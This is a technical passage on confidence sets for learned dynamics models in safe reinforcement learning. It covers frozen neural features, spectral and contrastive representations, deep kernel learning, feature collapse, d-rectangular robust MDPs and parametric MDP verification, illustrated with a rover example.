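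A designer can bound ζ without guessing if the error has a known source. Dasarathy and colleagues study a problem in which rewards are exactly linear in the full feature vectors, but the learner sees only some entries of each vector and fills in the rest. They prove that the error from filling in entries, which is the only model error, falls like 1/√t after t rounds. The errors over T rounds therefore add up to order √T and do not change the growth rate of the regret. Their bound still assumes that rewards are linear in the full features and that the features vary in only a few directions.

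## Linear models on frozen neural features

For a rover that steers by camera, engineers usually take the features from a neural network. The layers before the last one turn an input into a list of numbers, and the last layer multiplies this list by a matrix. With the earlier layers held fixed, the network is a linear model, so the confidence ellipsoid applies to its last layer. The usual procedure has five steps:

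1. Train a network on an existing log, for instance to predict the next state.
2. Freeze every layer except the last. The frozen layers are now a known feature map φ̂ with d entries.
3. Collect new transitions, or set aside a part of the log that plays no role in training.
4. Fit a new last layer to these transitions by ridge regression on φ̂. If the targets are the coordinates of the next state, the result is the model s′ = Wφ̂(s, a) + ε.
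5. Compute the Gram matrix and the ellipsoid, and widen the ellipsoid for model error.

Given the frozen network, the widened ellipsoid is provably valid with probability at least 1 − δ over the new data, whatever the architecture and however badly training went. Even a network with random weights would work if its misspecification level ζ were small and known, but nobody knows ζ for a trained network.

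### Why the last layer needs fresh data

The ellipsoid requires each feature vector to be fixed before the noise in its outcome occurs. A network trained on the same outcomes violates this condition because its features depend on the noise.

Suppose a rover attempts 1,000 legs and each succeeds with probability ½, whatever the terrain. Training searches through a billion candidate features, each equal to +1 or −1 on every leg and unrelated to the outcomes, and picks the one that fits best. That feature's regression weight will be about 0.095 by chance. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the confidence ellipsoid for a single feature is an interval from about 0.02 to 0.17, which excludes the true weight of 0. On 1,000 new legs, the same feature's estimated weight would typically be within 0.016 of 0.

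Dividing δ among the billion candidates would also make the interval valid, by increasing its half-width from 0.073 to 0.13. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, the same correction would require about four billion legs to reach a half-width of 0.05, whereas fresh data make the correction unnecessary.

Frozen features cannot improve while the regression runs. Dasarathy and colleagues face this problem in a linear bandit whose learner estimates a low-dimensional representation as it goes. If the learner kept updating the representation and applied it to old data, the usual proof would fail, because the noise terms would no longer have mean zero given the past and each step would change the Gram matrix by more than the latest observation's term. Their algorithm therefore freezes the representation for an epoch, uses only rewards from that epoch, and makes each epoch twice as long as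 the one before. Freezing the representation only once would make regret grow like T^{2/3} instead of √T. In some experiments they also reuse all the old rewards, but they leave the analysis of that version to future work.

### Contrastive and spectral features

Fitting a low-rank kernel by maximum likelihood requires the probabilities φ(s, a)·μ(s′) to add up to 1 over all next states. For camera images, nobody can compute that sum. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning*, avoid it by writing the kernel as φ(s, a)·μ(s′)p(s′), where p is a fixed distribution that is easy to sample from. In the simplest version, they draw K fake next states s̃ⱼ from p for every recorded transition and train the network to pick out the real one, by maximising the average logarithm of

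φ(s, a)·μ(s′) / (φ(s, a)·μ(s′) + Σⱼ φ(s, a)·μ(s̃ⱼ)).

As K goes to infinity, the result approaches the maximum-likelihood estimate. However, multiplying φ(s, a) by a positive number that varies between state-action pairs leaves this ratio unchanged. Such rescaling moves the features off the hyperplane on which a linear MDP's features must lie. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest a penalty that pushes the total probability at each recorded pair towards 1.

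CTRL learns a value function on top of φ̂ without letting the value function's errors change φ̂. It adds the bonus α√(φ̂ᵀΛ⁻¹φ̂) to explore and subtracts the same quantity when learning from offline data. It uses the same transitions to train φ̂ and to compute the Gram matrix for the ellipsoid. The theorem accounts for this reuse through the logarithm of the number of candidate models, as in the low-rank section. It assumes that the true kernel is a candidate, that there are finitely many actions and that K is infinite. For d = 10, ten actions and an effective horizon of 20, it guarantees a shortfall of at most 1 after about 3 × 10¹² samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

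The experiments ran for 200,000 steps on simulated robots, most of which have continuous actions, so the theorem does not apply to those. Zhang and colleagues compared CTRL with SAC, a standard algorithm that learns values without a transition model. Averaged over four runs, CTRL scored 4,889 against 4,001 on HalfCheetah and 3,241 against 2,216 on Walker, but 1,606 against 1,794 on Humanoid. On a running task with sparse rewards it scored 697 against 312. CTRL's scores come from a version with a small nonlinear network on top of φ̂. With a strictly linear value function, its score on Hopper fell from 2,911 to 775. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the linear function could not represent the exploration bonus. They checked the learned kernel directly with a heat map for a four-room maze, in which the predicted positions cover the simulated ones.

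Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*, compare several ways to train such features. One of them, the spectral contrastive loss, minimises

E[(φ(s, a)·ν(s̃))²] − 2E[φ(s, a)·ν(s′)],

where s′ is the real next state and s̃ is a state drawn at random from the data. Up to a constant, this is the average squared error in predicting the ratio P(s′ | s, a)/P(s′), where P(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the data. The best d features span the d strongest singular directions of a rescaled transition table. Gao and colleagues point out that a finite d limits which transitions and values the features can express. Their other methods train latent-variable models, or models in which the probability is proportional to exp(φ·ν). These can have infinitely many features, which the exponential version approximates with a finite random sample.

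On more than 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems, the spectral methods generally beat algorithms without a transition model, especially when the dynamics were complex. With camera input, they matched or beat the best model-based algorithms. *Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains the features with a contrastive loss and learns values separately on top of them. High scores are evidence that the features represent the values of good policies, but they provide little evidence about ζ, which depends on the worst state-action pair and on every event.

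### Deep kernel learning

A Gaussian process can replace the linear last layer on top of the network. In deep kernel learning, the similarity between inputs z and z′ is k(g(z), g(z′)), where g is the network and k is an ordinary kernel such as the squared exponential.

*Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) trains the network g to predict the dynamics, freezes it, and then fits the Gaussian process to a much smaller subset of the data. The predicted means and variances are used to compute an interval for every transition probability between regions of the state space, and a model checker finds a controller that works for all values in the intervals. The paper compares this method with a Gaussian process without a network on three simulated systems. The table gives the largest values over 100,000 test points for one action.

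| System | Data per action: network / Gaussian process | Error of the mean, plain → deep kernel | Predicted standard deviation, plain → deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables | 1,000 / 100 | 0.68 → 0.17 | 0.35 → 0.13 |
| Car, three state variables | 10,000 / 400 | 1.85 → 0.09 | 0.53 → 0.15 |
| Car, five state variables | 50,000 / 250 | 0.75 → 0.13 | 0.78 → 0.18 |

The plain process used only the smaller datasets. When Reed and colleagues restricted the network to the same data, the errors of the deep kernel were 0.20, 0.17 and 0.23, still well below those of the plain process. For the three-variable car, which had to overtake a stationary one, they certified a success probability of at least 0.95 from 43% of the state space with the deep kernel, against 37% with the plain process. The computation took about 7.5 hours with the deep kernel, against 82 with the plain process.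 They also simulated 1,000 runs from each of several starting points with high certified probabilities, and every run succeeded.

The deep kernel can also be badly overconfident. For one of the four actions in the two-variable system, the true dynamics were within two standard deviations of only 21% of the predictions. Adding a layer or changing the training settings raised this above 95%. Reed and colleagues could detect the overconfidence because they had written the simulator. Their correctness theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem assumes that the true dynamics are a random draw from the Gaussian process. The smaller dataset was also not fresh, because it was a subset of the network's training data.

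In their best architecture, the process for each state variable takes only the network's prediction of that variable as input. If the network makes the same prediction at two states, the process cannot distinguish them, so it can correct the network's errors only where all states that share a prediction need the same correction.

### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian last layer keeps the linear output layer and puts a normal distribution on its weights. *Multi-stage model predictive control for slug flow crystallizers using uncertainty-aware surrogate models* (2025) describes the common way to train one, which is to choose the earlier layers that maximise the probability of the training data, averaged over the random weights of the last layer. The resulting standard deviation is σ√(φ̂ᵀΛ⁻¹φ̂), the same width as in the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid multiplies this width by a larger factor so that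 its guarantee holds for one fixed weight vector and for inputs that a controller chooses as it learns.

Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*, use the ellipsoid's factor in a controller for a simulated district heating network. Their recurrent network carries six memory variables from step to step and predicts the plant's power and the water temperature at the most distant customer. They train it on ten days of simulated data, then freeze everything except the 14 output weights. The controller updates these weights from new measurements and makes only plans whose entire prediction intervals lie within the operating limits. It explores until the cost of its cautious plan is close to that of an optimistic one. Over the one-day test, with 288 measurements and δ = 0.01, the noise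 part of the radius is at most about 7.6, compared with 2.6 for a Bayesian 99% interval.

Boca de Giuli and colleagues prove that the outputs stay within limits at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, and that each exploration phase ends after finitely many iterations. The theorem assumes that the memory part of the pretrained network is exactly right (ζ = 0). Their simulation satisfies this assumption because the "true" output weights are the ones that offline training found. The controller starts from 30% of those values, and they report operating costs comparable to those of a controller that knows the weights. The simulation therefore tests the learning of the last layer but not the effect of errors in the frozen part. Such errors could arise because the memory depends only on past supply temperatures. If a customer's valve sticks, the memory variables are the same as if it had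 not, so no choice of output weights can predict both cases. All customer demands were constant in the simulation.

### When different situations get the same features

This failure, called feature collapse, is serious because the width √(φ̂ᵀΛ⁻¹φ̂) depends on an input only through its features. Suppose a network gives wet ground and ice the same feature vector, of length 1, and the rover has driven 10,000 times on wet ground and never on ice. With λ = 1, the width on ice is about 0.01, the same as on wet ground.

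Activation functions that level off can cause collapse far from the data. If a feature is tanh(v), where v is the speed in metres per second, it equals 0.995 at 3 m/s and 1.000 at 30 m/s. The ellipsoid therefore gives nearly the same uncertainty at both speeds, even if the data contain no speeds near 30 m/s. An ordinary Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel would return to its prior uncertainty at 30 m/s.

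Collapse can happen even when the training data contain both situations and the training loss reaches its minimum. For example, suppose the rover on the ring-shaped track from the section on linearity assumptions aims for points spread evenly around the track, which is 100 noise widths long. A random 0.1% of its drives are on ice, and it falls on 30% of these and on 1% of the others. In the rescaled transition table, the direction that separates ice from other ground has a singular value of about 0.09, but 69 directions that describe only position have larger singular values. A network with 64 features that exactly minimises the spectral contrastive loss therefore gives ice and dry ground the same features.

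New data will not fix this. A regression of falls on the frozen features predicts a fall probability of about 1% everywhere. After a million new drives, the interval without a correction for ζ has a half-width of about 0.1, so on ice it excludes the true value of 30%. Any last layer is off by at least 0.145 on one of the two probabilities, 1% and 30%, so ζ is at least 0.145. With 64 features, the worst-case correction ζ√d is above 1, so the corrected interval contains every probability.

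*Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities* (2026) states that, for models that combine several kinds of input, the mean squared error of any correction that reads only the frozen features has two parts. A better correction reduces one part, but the other comes from information the features have lost, and no such correction can reduce it.

In the ice example, the lost information raises the mean squared error of the fall predictions by less than 1%, so it is hard to see in an average. It is obvious when a tester groups the million drives by terrain, because about 300 of the 1,000 drives on ice ended in a fall and the model predicted 10. A tester who doesn't know which grouping matters could use half of the new data to train a second network that predicts the frozen model's errors from the raw inputs, then check its predictions on the other half. This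 can reveal a large ζ, but as with the residual checks in the previous section, finding nothing does not give an upper bound on ζ. It also cannot reveal whether the features fail to distinguish terrain in the data from a kind the rover has never seen.

Other methods try to keep the uncertainty large far from the data. SNGP and DUE, neural networks with a Gaussian-process output layer, restrict the earlier layers so that distant inputs keep different features. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) proposes K-DAREK, whose error bounds grow with the distance from the data. In its experiments, which include safe control, K-DAREK's bounds were violated less often than those of SNGP and DUE when their prediction accuracy was competitive, and K-DAREK scaled to large datasets better than Gaussian processes.

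Preserving distances also conflicts with the purpose of the features. A useful φ̂ ignores differences that do not affect the next state, such as the colour of the sky in a camera image. A network that preserves every difference keeps the high input dimension, so it needs more data as that dimension grows, as kernel models do. The designer would already need to know the dynamics to tell which differences are safe to ignore.

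### Guarantees for pretrained networks

Recent guarantees for pretrained networks usually rely on an assumption about their accuracy. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) defines a set of state-action pairs where an ensemble of networks has low estimated uncertainty, and assumes that the predicted mean next state is correct throughout this set. Feature collapse can violate that assumption without raising the estimated uncertainty. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) computes the exact set of inputs for which a learned predictor's output satisfies a limit. If the predictor is within ε of the true function everywhere, tightening the limit by ε leaves only inputs for which the true function satisfies the original limit. The paper's guarantee for the true function requires such an ε.

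*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) accounts for sampling error in the part fitted on top of the network. It fits an ellipsoid to each class of inputs in the network's feature space and proves that the certified robustness radius is close to the one the true class parameters would give. The setting is classification, so the features don't have to predict a next state. For dynamical systems, Samari, Abate and colleagues write in their survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) that the mismatch between an identified model and the true system remains difficult to quantify. The survey focuses on methods that work directly from data without identifying a model.

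One way to avoid ζ is to test the finished policy as a black box. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes methods that run a learned policy many times from states that a learned certificate marks as safe, then bound the rate of safety violations. The bound has a small probability of being wrong because the sample was unrepresentative. For example, if 3,000 independent runs on the real system are all safe, the violation rate is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, however poor the features are. The bound applies to one policy and one distribution of starting states, so the designer has to repeat the runs after every change to the policy. A valid confidence set for the transitions would cover the new policy without further runs.

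## Robust MDPs with uncertainty attached to features

The confidence sets in the previous sections account for limited data about a fixed system. But a rover's site may change between testing and deployment, for instance when dust settles on the gravel, and then even a perfect estimate of the old kernel is wrong. To handle such changes, the designer of a robust MDP places a set of kernels around the nominal kernel P⁰, which produced the data, and looks for the policy with the best robust value over that set. If P⁰ is a linear MDP, the designer can attach the uncertainty to the d measures in μ instead of to each state-action pair.

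### The d-rectangular set

The construction needs the form of linear MDP from the terrain example, in which the features are shares that add up to 1 and each measure μ⁰ᵢ is a probability distribution, which we call a factor. The d-rectangular set of radius ρ contains every kernel of the form

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) μᵢ(s′), with TV(μᵢ, μ⁰ᵢ) ≤ ρ for each i.

An imaginary adversary picks each factor from its own ball to minimize the policy's value. For example, if driving on sand becomes more dangerous, every route becomes more dangerous in proportion to its share of sand.

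Suppose the first factor always leads to a state with future reward 1, the second to a state with future reward 0.5, and a failure state has value 0. A route with φ = (½, ½) then has expected value 0.75. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary moves a tenth of each factor's probability to the failure state, which lowers the factors' expected values to 0.9 and 0.45 and the route's value to 0.675. If the uncertainty set is instead a ball of radius 0.1 around the mixture, the adversary can take the whole 0.1 from the better state, which lowers the route's value further, to 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

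The d-rectangular worst case is linear in φ, since 0.675 is the average of 0.9 and 0.45. The other set agrees with it at φ = (1, 0) and φ = (0, 1) but gives 0.65 halfway between them, so its worst case is not linear. In general, the adversary can minimise each factor's expected value separately, because the weights φᵢ are non-negative and the balls do not constrain one another. The robust action value is therefore

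Q_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)·(θ_h + ν_h), where ν_{h,i} is the lowest average of V_{h+1} over the i-th ball.

The same factors are worst at every state-action pair, so dynamic programming selects one consistent set of factors even though it minimises separately at each pair. This argument would fail if some φᵢ were negative at one pair and positive at another, because the adversary would raise the i-th factor's value at one and lower it at the other. The recursion lets the adversary pick new factors at each time step, so if the real factors change once and then stay fixed, the bound is valid but may be lower than necessary.

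### From factor models to linear MDPs

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, showed how to plan with such sets when the nominal kernel is known. Goh and colleagues had used the same factor model in 2014 to evaluate policies in a healthcare application. The separate balls are essential. Any uncertainty set at all fits the factor model if each state-action pair has its own factor, and for general sets it is NP-complete to decide whether even one fixed policy's worst value exceeds a given number. With a separate set for each factor, a simple iteration finds the best robust policy in polynomial time:

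1. For each factor, find the distribution in its set with the lowest average of the current value function, and record that average as νᵢ.
2. For each state, set the new value to the maximum over actions of the reward plus the discounted sum Σφᵢ(s, a)νᵢ.

Goyal and Grand-Clement also prove that the best robust policy can be deterministic. But when an uncertainty set constrains all the actions in a state jointly, the best policy may have to randomise.

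They tested the method on a model of a machine with eight stages of wear and two repair states. They fitted 12 factors to the nominal kernel and assumed that each probability in a factor could change by at most a known amount τ. At τ = 0.09, the best nominal policy kept 90.0% of its reward in the worst case over the factor set, and 85.5% over a set with separate uncertainty at each state. But the robust policy for the factor set was the same as the nominal policy at every τ they tried, so robust planning changed only the predicted worst case. The 12 factors did not simplify the model, since ten point masses can represent every kernel on ten states. The milder worst case over the factor set is an advantage only if the real machine changes in the way the factors allow.

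A designer may trust the factors only in part of the state space. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines the two kinds of set, using shared factors for some states and a separate uncertainty set for each of the others. For example, a rover model could use shared terrain factors for open ground and a separate uncertainty set for the charging dock.

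Ma and colleagues (2022) brought the factor set into reinforcement learning by combining it with the linear MDP, and measured the size of the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Liu and Xu (2024), in *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, credit them with the idea but report technical flaws in the proofs. The Kullback–Leibler version also requires the learner to take the logarithm of a regression estimate, which can multiply the error by a factor exponential in H. Liu and Xu (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use total variation.

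### Learning the worst case by regression

For total variation, and a value function V whose minimum is 0 at a failure state, the worst case has the formula

min over μ of E_μ[V] = max over α of {E_μ⁰[min(V, α)] − ρα}.

The adversary moves probability ρ from the most valuable states to the failure state, and the best α is the lowest value from which it takes probability. For the first factor in the example, α = 1 gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

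The right-hand side contains only an average under the nominal kernel, and this average is linear in φ. Ridge regression of min(V(s′), α) on φ therefore estimates it for all d factors at once, without estimating the factors themselves. Every α gives a valid lower bound, so a designer may fix α in advance. The term E_μ⁰[min(V, α)] is then the worst case for an adversary who may move any amount of probability but incurs a penalty of α per unit. This regularised version avoids the maximisation, but the designer has to choose α instead of ρ.

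The online algorithm of Liu and Xu, DR-LSVI-UCB, follows LSVI-UCB with these targets. Because each factor has its own best α, the learner solves d separate regressions, and the exploration bonus becomes

β Σ φᵢ(s, a)√((Λ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ) instead of β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

The new bonus can be much larger. Suppose the rover has made 1,000 drives, all on routes that are half sand and half gravel, and λ = 1. At φ = (½, ½) the ordinary width is 0.03, while the sum in the new bonus is 0.71. Some increase is justified because the data cannot rule out other factors that would make the worst case lower. If both factors led to each of the two states in the example with probability ½, the drives would look the same, but the worst case on this route would be 0.65 instead of 0.675. The sum still overstates the difficulty here. A shift of ρ lowers the average of a function with values between 0 and 1 by at most ρ, so the designer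 can always subtract ρ from the ordinary lower bound instead.

Without a failure state, the adversary can move probability to states that never occur in the nominal system, and how bad those states are cannot be learned from any amount of data. Liu, Wang and Xu (2024) prove in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* that in this case every algorithm can have an average shortfall of order ρH, however many episodes it runs. The probability of staying safe satisfies the failure-state requirement automatically, because unsafe states act as failure states in the first section's construction.

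### Sample sizes and coverage

A policy's shortfall is now the gap between its robust value and the best achievable robust value. The online bound for DR-LSVI-UCB is of order d²H²/√K after K episodes. It assumes that every policy explores all feature directions at every step, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ is of order 1/d. A rover that always chooses sand violates this assumption. Any deterministic policy also violates it if all episodes begin in the same state, as they do in Liu and Xu's own simulated linear MDP, because there is then only one feature vector at the first step.

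We-DRIVE-U, a later algorithm by Liu, Wang and Xu, weights each observation by an estimate of its variance. For large K it achieves a shortfall of order dH·min{1/ρ, H}/√K. The factor min{1/ρ, H} appears because the adversary limits how much any policy can earn. It can move a share ρ of every factor's probability to the worst state, which acts like a discount of 1 − ρ per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, robust values therefore span at most (1 − (1 − ρ)^H)/ρ, which is 8.8 instead of 20 for ρ = 0.1 and H = 20. Liu and Xu describe this move as the worst case, which is true only if all the states a factor reaches are equally valuable, but the bound only requires that the move be available. We-DRIVE-U also changes its policy only about dH ln(1 + H²K) times, so it suits systems where changing the controller often is impractical.

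Two papers study fixed datasets. In *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*, Wang, Shi and Chi (2024) present DROP, an algorithm that subtracts the bonus instead of adding it. Liu and Xu do the same in their offline paper and add variance weights in a second version, VA-DRPVI. The table compares the rates up to constants and logarithms. C₁ and C, which are at least 1, measure how well the data cover the best robust policy.

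| Algorithm | Data | Shortfall after K episodes | Episodes for a shortfall of 1 at d = 10, H = 20, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and colleagues (2023), as Wang and colleagues report it | Fixed log, partial coverage | √(C₁d⁴H⁴/K) | 1.6 × 10⁹ · C₁ |
| DROP, Wang and colleagues | Fixed log, partial coverage | √(Cd²H⁴/K) | 1.6 × 10⁷ · C |
| VA-DRPVI, Liu and Xu | Fixed log that covers all feature directions well | dH·min{1/ρ, H}/√K | 4 × 10⁶ |
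| DR-LSVI-UCB, Liu and Xu | Online, every policy explores all directions | d²H²/√K | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| We-DRIVE-U, Liu and colleagues | Online | dH·min{1/ρ, H}/√K | 4 × 10⁶ |
| Lower bound, Liu and colleagues | Online | d√H·min{1/ρ, H}/√K | 2 × 10⁵ |

The theorems do not support the small numbers in the last column. The bound for VA-DRPVI applies only once K exceeds about d³H⁶, which is 6 × 10¹⁰ here, ignoring constants. With its printed constants, the DROP bound falls to 1 only after about 6 × 10¹² episodes. The DROP theorem also requires K to exceed a constant times a logarithm, divided by the smallest positive probability of any state-action pair in the data. If the data can include a million different pairs at some step, that probability is at most 10⁻⁶, so the required K can again grow with the number of states.

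Coverage is a stricter requirement here than in ordinary offline learning, where the log only had to cover the path of the best policy in the real system. The shortfall bounds now contain the sum of widths along the path of the best robust policy, under whichever kernel in the set makes that sum largest. Suppose the log has no drives on rock, and that policy never meets rock in the nominal system. If some kernel in the set puts the rover in a rocky area with probability ρ, the bound includes a term of about ρβ that more drives on sand will not reduce. Liu and Xu prove that, in the offline setting, this worst-kernel sum is unavoidable up to a factor of about √d. A designer cannot check in advance whether the log has enough coverage, because the best robust policy is unknown and the set contains infinitely many kernels.

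### Experiments with a radius set by hand

Liu and Xu tested DR-LSVI-UCB on a problem with five states, three steps and four factors. After training, they moved a share q of one factor's probability at the first step from the goal state to the failure state. They had set ρ = 0.5 for that factor and step, and ρ = 0 everywhere else. Ordinary LSVI-UCB earned more reward than DR-LSVI-UCB when q was small and much less when q was moderate or large.

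In a second test, the learner had to decide when to exercise a stock option. At each step, the price rose with probability 0.5 in training and with a probability between 0.15 and 0.85 in testing. The robust policies, trained with several values of ρ, earned more stable rewards across the test settings and beat the ordinary policy when the price rose much more often than in training.

Both results show that a robust policy helps when the shift resembles the one the designer planned for, but neither includes a method for choosing ρ when the shift is unknown.

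### Where the radius would have to come from

Wang and colleagues describe their uncertainty set as "prescribed", and in all these papers ρ is an input to the algorithm. In the theorems, the bonus accounts for sampling error, and the guarantee covers kernels within ρ of the true nominal kernel. So ρ has to cover only the change between testing and deployment, and if nothing changes, ρ = 0 is correct.

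The choice of ρ strongly affects a safety bound. If the rover never fails in the nominal system, its robust probability of surviving twenty steps is (1 − ρ)²⁰, which is 0.12 for ρ = 0.1. Keeping this probability above 0.9 requires ρ to be at most about 0.005. A designer who picks ρ to get an acceptable bound is assuming the safety that the bound is meant to establish.

The set would become a confidence set if it were instead centred on estimated factors, with ρ large enough to cover their errors. But the factors of a linear MDP can be arbitrary distributions, and no finite sample is enough to estimate those accurately in total variation, as shown in the section on linear MDPs. Even with only a million states, reducing the error to 0.005 takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ drives on each pure terrain at each step.

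Measuring the change has the same problem. If the failure rate on sand rises from 1% to 6%, then ρ is at least 0.05, but a log from the new site cannot give an upper bound on ρ. A designer with plenty of data from the new site would not need ρ, because regression on those data would bound the policy's safety there directly.

Calibration is more promising for a site nobody has visited, if the designer accepts a weaker guarantee than a total variation radius. The designer fixes a policy and computes its probability of staying safe from each state and step in the nominal system. At each of 19 earlier sites, the designer then measures how far the average of this function over next states falls below its nominal average, on each terrain at each step. Let D be the largest fall at any site. If the new site comes from the same population as the others, its largest fall exceeds D with probability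 at most 1/20. When it does not exceed D, the policy's safety probability there is at least its nominal value minus HD, by the same argument as in the simulation lemma. Errors in the measured averages would add to D. The bound has a confidence level, but it covers only one policy and requires data from many sites, while the papers above assume data from only one.

The calibration also assumes that the new site has the same factor structure. Liu and Xu argue for that structure because a separate ball around each state-action pair may contain transitions that would never happen, which leads to conservative policies. But real changes need not follow the factors. In the example with values 1 and 0.5, a loose slab on one route could move 0.1 of that route's probability from the better state to failure. The true value would then be 0.65, below the d-rectangular bound of 0.675, even though the kernel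 has changed by only ρ.

A designer who doubts the factor structure can use the ball around each mixture. Its worst case at a state-action pair is

max over α of {φ(s, a)·z(α) − ρα},

where z(α) is the weight vector from the regression on min(V, α). The designer has to repeat the search over α at every pair the algorithm visits, and the result is no longer linear in φ. But the bound then holds for every shift of at most ρ, and its confidence interval needs only the ordinary width √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). If the regression targets come from separate data for each step, the loss of linearity does no harm to the regression, because the average of min(V, α) under the nominal kernel is still linear in φ.

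In a linear mixture model, the designer can estimate the size of the shift from data. Liu and Xu's 2025 paper on these models places the uncertainty on the weights θ. With three simulators, a confidence radius β of 3 and a smallest Gram matrix eigenvalue of 2,700, the bound in the section on linear mixtures puts the estimated kernel within 0.05 of the true one. Estimating the kernel once before the change and once after therefore gives the distance between the old and new systems to within 0.1. The worst weights generally differ between state-action pairs, so dynamic programming requires letting the adversary choose them separately at each pair, which enlarges the set. Even then, every kernel in the set mixes the same simulators, so the set omits any hazard that none of them includes.

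## Verifying safety against a learned confidence set

Suppose the rover can leave its shelter safely only if both satellite links work. If the links fail independently, the probability of a safe departure is θ₁θ₂, the product of their reliabilities. After 500 transmissions on each channel, about 90% of them successful, the ellipsoid from the section on linear regression is a disc of radius 0.159 around (0.9, 0.9). The estimate of θ₁θ₂ is 0.81, and the lowest value of θ₁θ₂ over the disc is about 0.62, where both reliabilities are about 0.79. A verifier who keeps only a separate interval for each link, from 0.741 to 1, gets 0.741² ≈ 0.55, because the minimum over the square is at a corner outside the disc.

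The exact worst case is easy to find with two unknowns and one product. But a real plan passes through thousands of states, so its probability of staying safe is a high-degree polynomial in the parameters.

### Why the exact worst case is hard to find

In a parametric MDP, the transition probabilities are known functions of a few unknown parameters. Schnitzer and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem that finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general when state-action pairs share unknown parameters. A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from, even when the policy is fixed.

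Computing a worst-case survival probability exactly can be NP-hard. Take a logical formula made of m clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", each with three different variables, and give every variable xᵢ a parameter θᵢ between 0 and 1. Each clause has a route, and a rover picks one of the m routes at random. On the route for the example clause, it passes three craters and falls into them with probabilities θ₁, 1 − θ₂ and θ₃, so it survives with probability (1 − θ₁)θ₂(1 − θ₃). If every θᵢ is 0 or 1, this is zero exactly when the corresponding truth values satisfy the clause. The average over all routes is linear in each θᵢ separately, so it reaches its minimum at some setting of 0s and 1s. The worst-case survival probability is therefore 0 if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and at least 1/m otherwise. A fast exact method for computing it would also solve the satisfiability problem,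 which is NP-complete.

Verifiers avoid this by letting the adversary choose the parameters separately at every state-action pair, which makes the set rectangular and allows dynamic programming. The larger set still contains the true system, so the lower bound stays valid. In the construction above, however, the adversary can set θ₁ to 1 on one route and to 0 on another, so the bound is 0 for every formula.

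The relaxation does not loosen the bound if the same parameters are worst at every step. The bound can also depend on how the designer divides the model into steps. If the rover uses link 1 at one step and link 2 at the next, the adversary can set θ₁ = 0.741 for the first step and θ₂ = 0.741 for the second, and the bound drops to 0.55. If a single step requires both links, the adversary must choose one θ for both, and the bound stays at 0.62.

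### Projecting intervals into parameter space

As described in the section on linear mixture models, Schnitzer and colleagues compute a confidence interval for each distinct formula and keep the parameter values consistent with all the intervals. They split δ evenly among the formulas that contain a parameter. If the formulas are linear, these values form a polytope.

Suppose the wind on a ridge blows from the north with probability θ and otherwise from the south, independently from hour to hour. The rover tips over if it sets out in a north wind and arrives in a south wind, which happens with probability θ(1 − θ). Separate measurements put both the north-wind and the south-wind probability between 0.4 and 0.7. If the two intervals are treated as unrelated, the risk could be as high as 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. But the two probabilities sum to 1, so neither can exceed 0.6, and the risk is at most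 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 even if θ can differ between departure and arrival. If θ is the same for the whole trip, the risk is at most 0.25.

Schnitzer and colleagues compare several sets that a verifier could use, all of which contain the true system with probability at least 1 − δ:

- The original interval for each formula. This gives an interval MDP, in which every transition probability has a lower and an upper limit.
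- A tightened interval for each formula. Two linear programs per formula find its smallest and largest value over the polytope, as in the step from 0.49 to 0.36.
- A separate choice of parameters from the polytope at each state-action pair. This set is never larger than the one with tightened intervals, but it requires a linear program for every pair in every round of dynamic programming.
- A box around the polytope, with one interval per parameter. It needs only two linear programs per parameter but can be looser than the original intervals. Suppose testers know that two reliabilities average exactly ½ and know nothing else about them. Each reliability can then be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the box also allows an average of 0 or 1.

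An interval MDP is easy to solve because the adversary's best choice at each state-action pair is to give every next state its lower limit, then assign the remaining probability to the worst states first, up to their upper limits. For example, suppose three next states have values 1, 0.5 and 0 and probability intervals 0.7–0.9, 0.05–0.2 and 0–0.15. The lower limits add up to 0.75. Of the remaining 0.25, 0.15 goes to the worst state and 0.10 to the middle one, which brings the middle state's total to 0.15. The robust value is therefore 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.775.

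Formulas with products of parameters make the problem nonlinear. Schnitzer and colleagues replace each product with linear inequalities called McCormick envelopes. If θ₁ and θ₂ are both at least l, then (θ₁ − l)(θ₂ − l) ≥ 0, and so

θ₁θ₂ ≥ l(θ₁ + θ₂) − l².

With l = 0.741, the smallest value of the right-hand side over the rover's disc is 0.618, against an exact worst case of 0.620.

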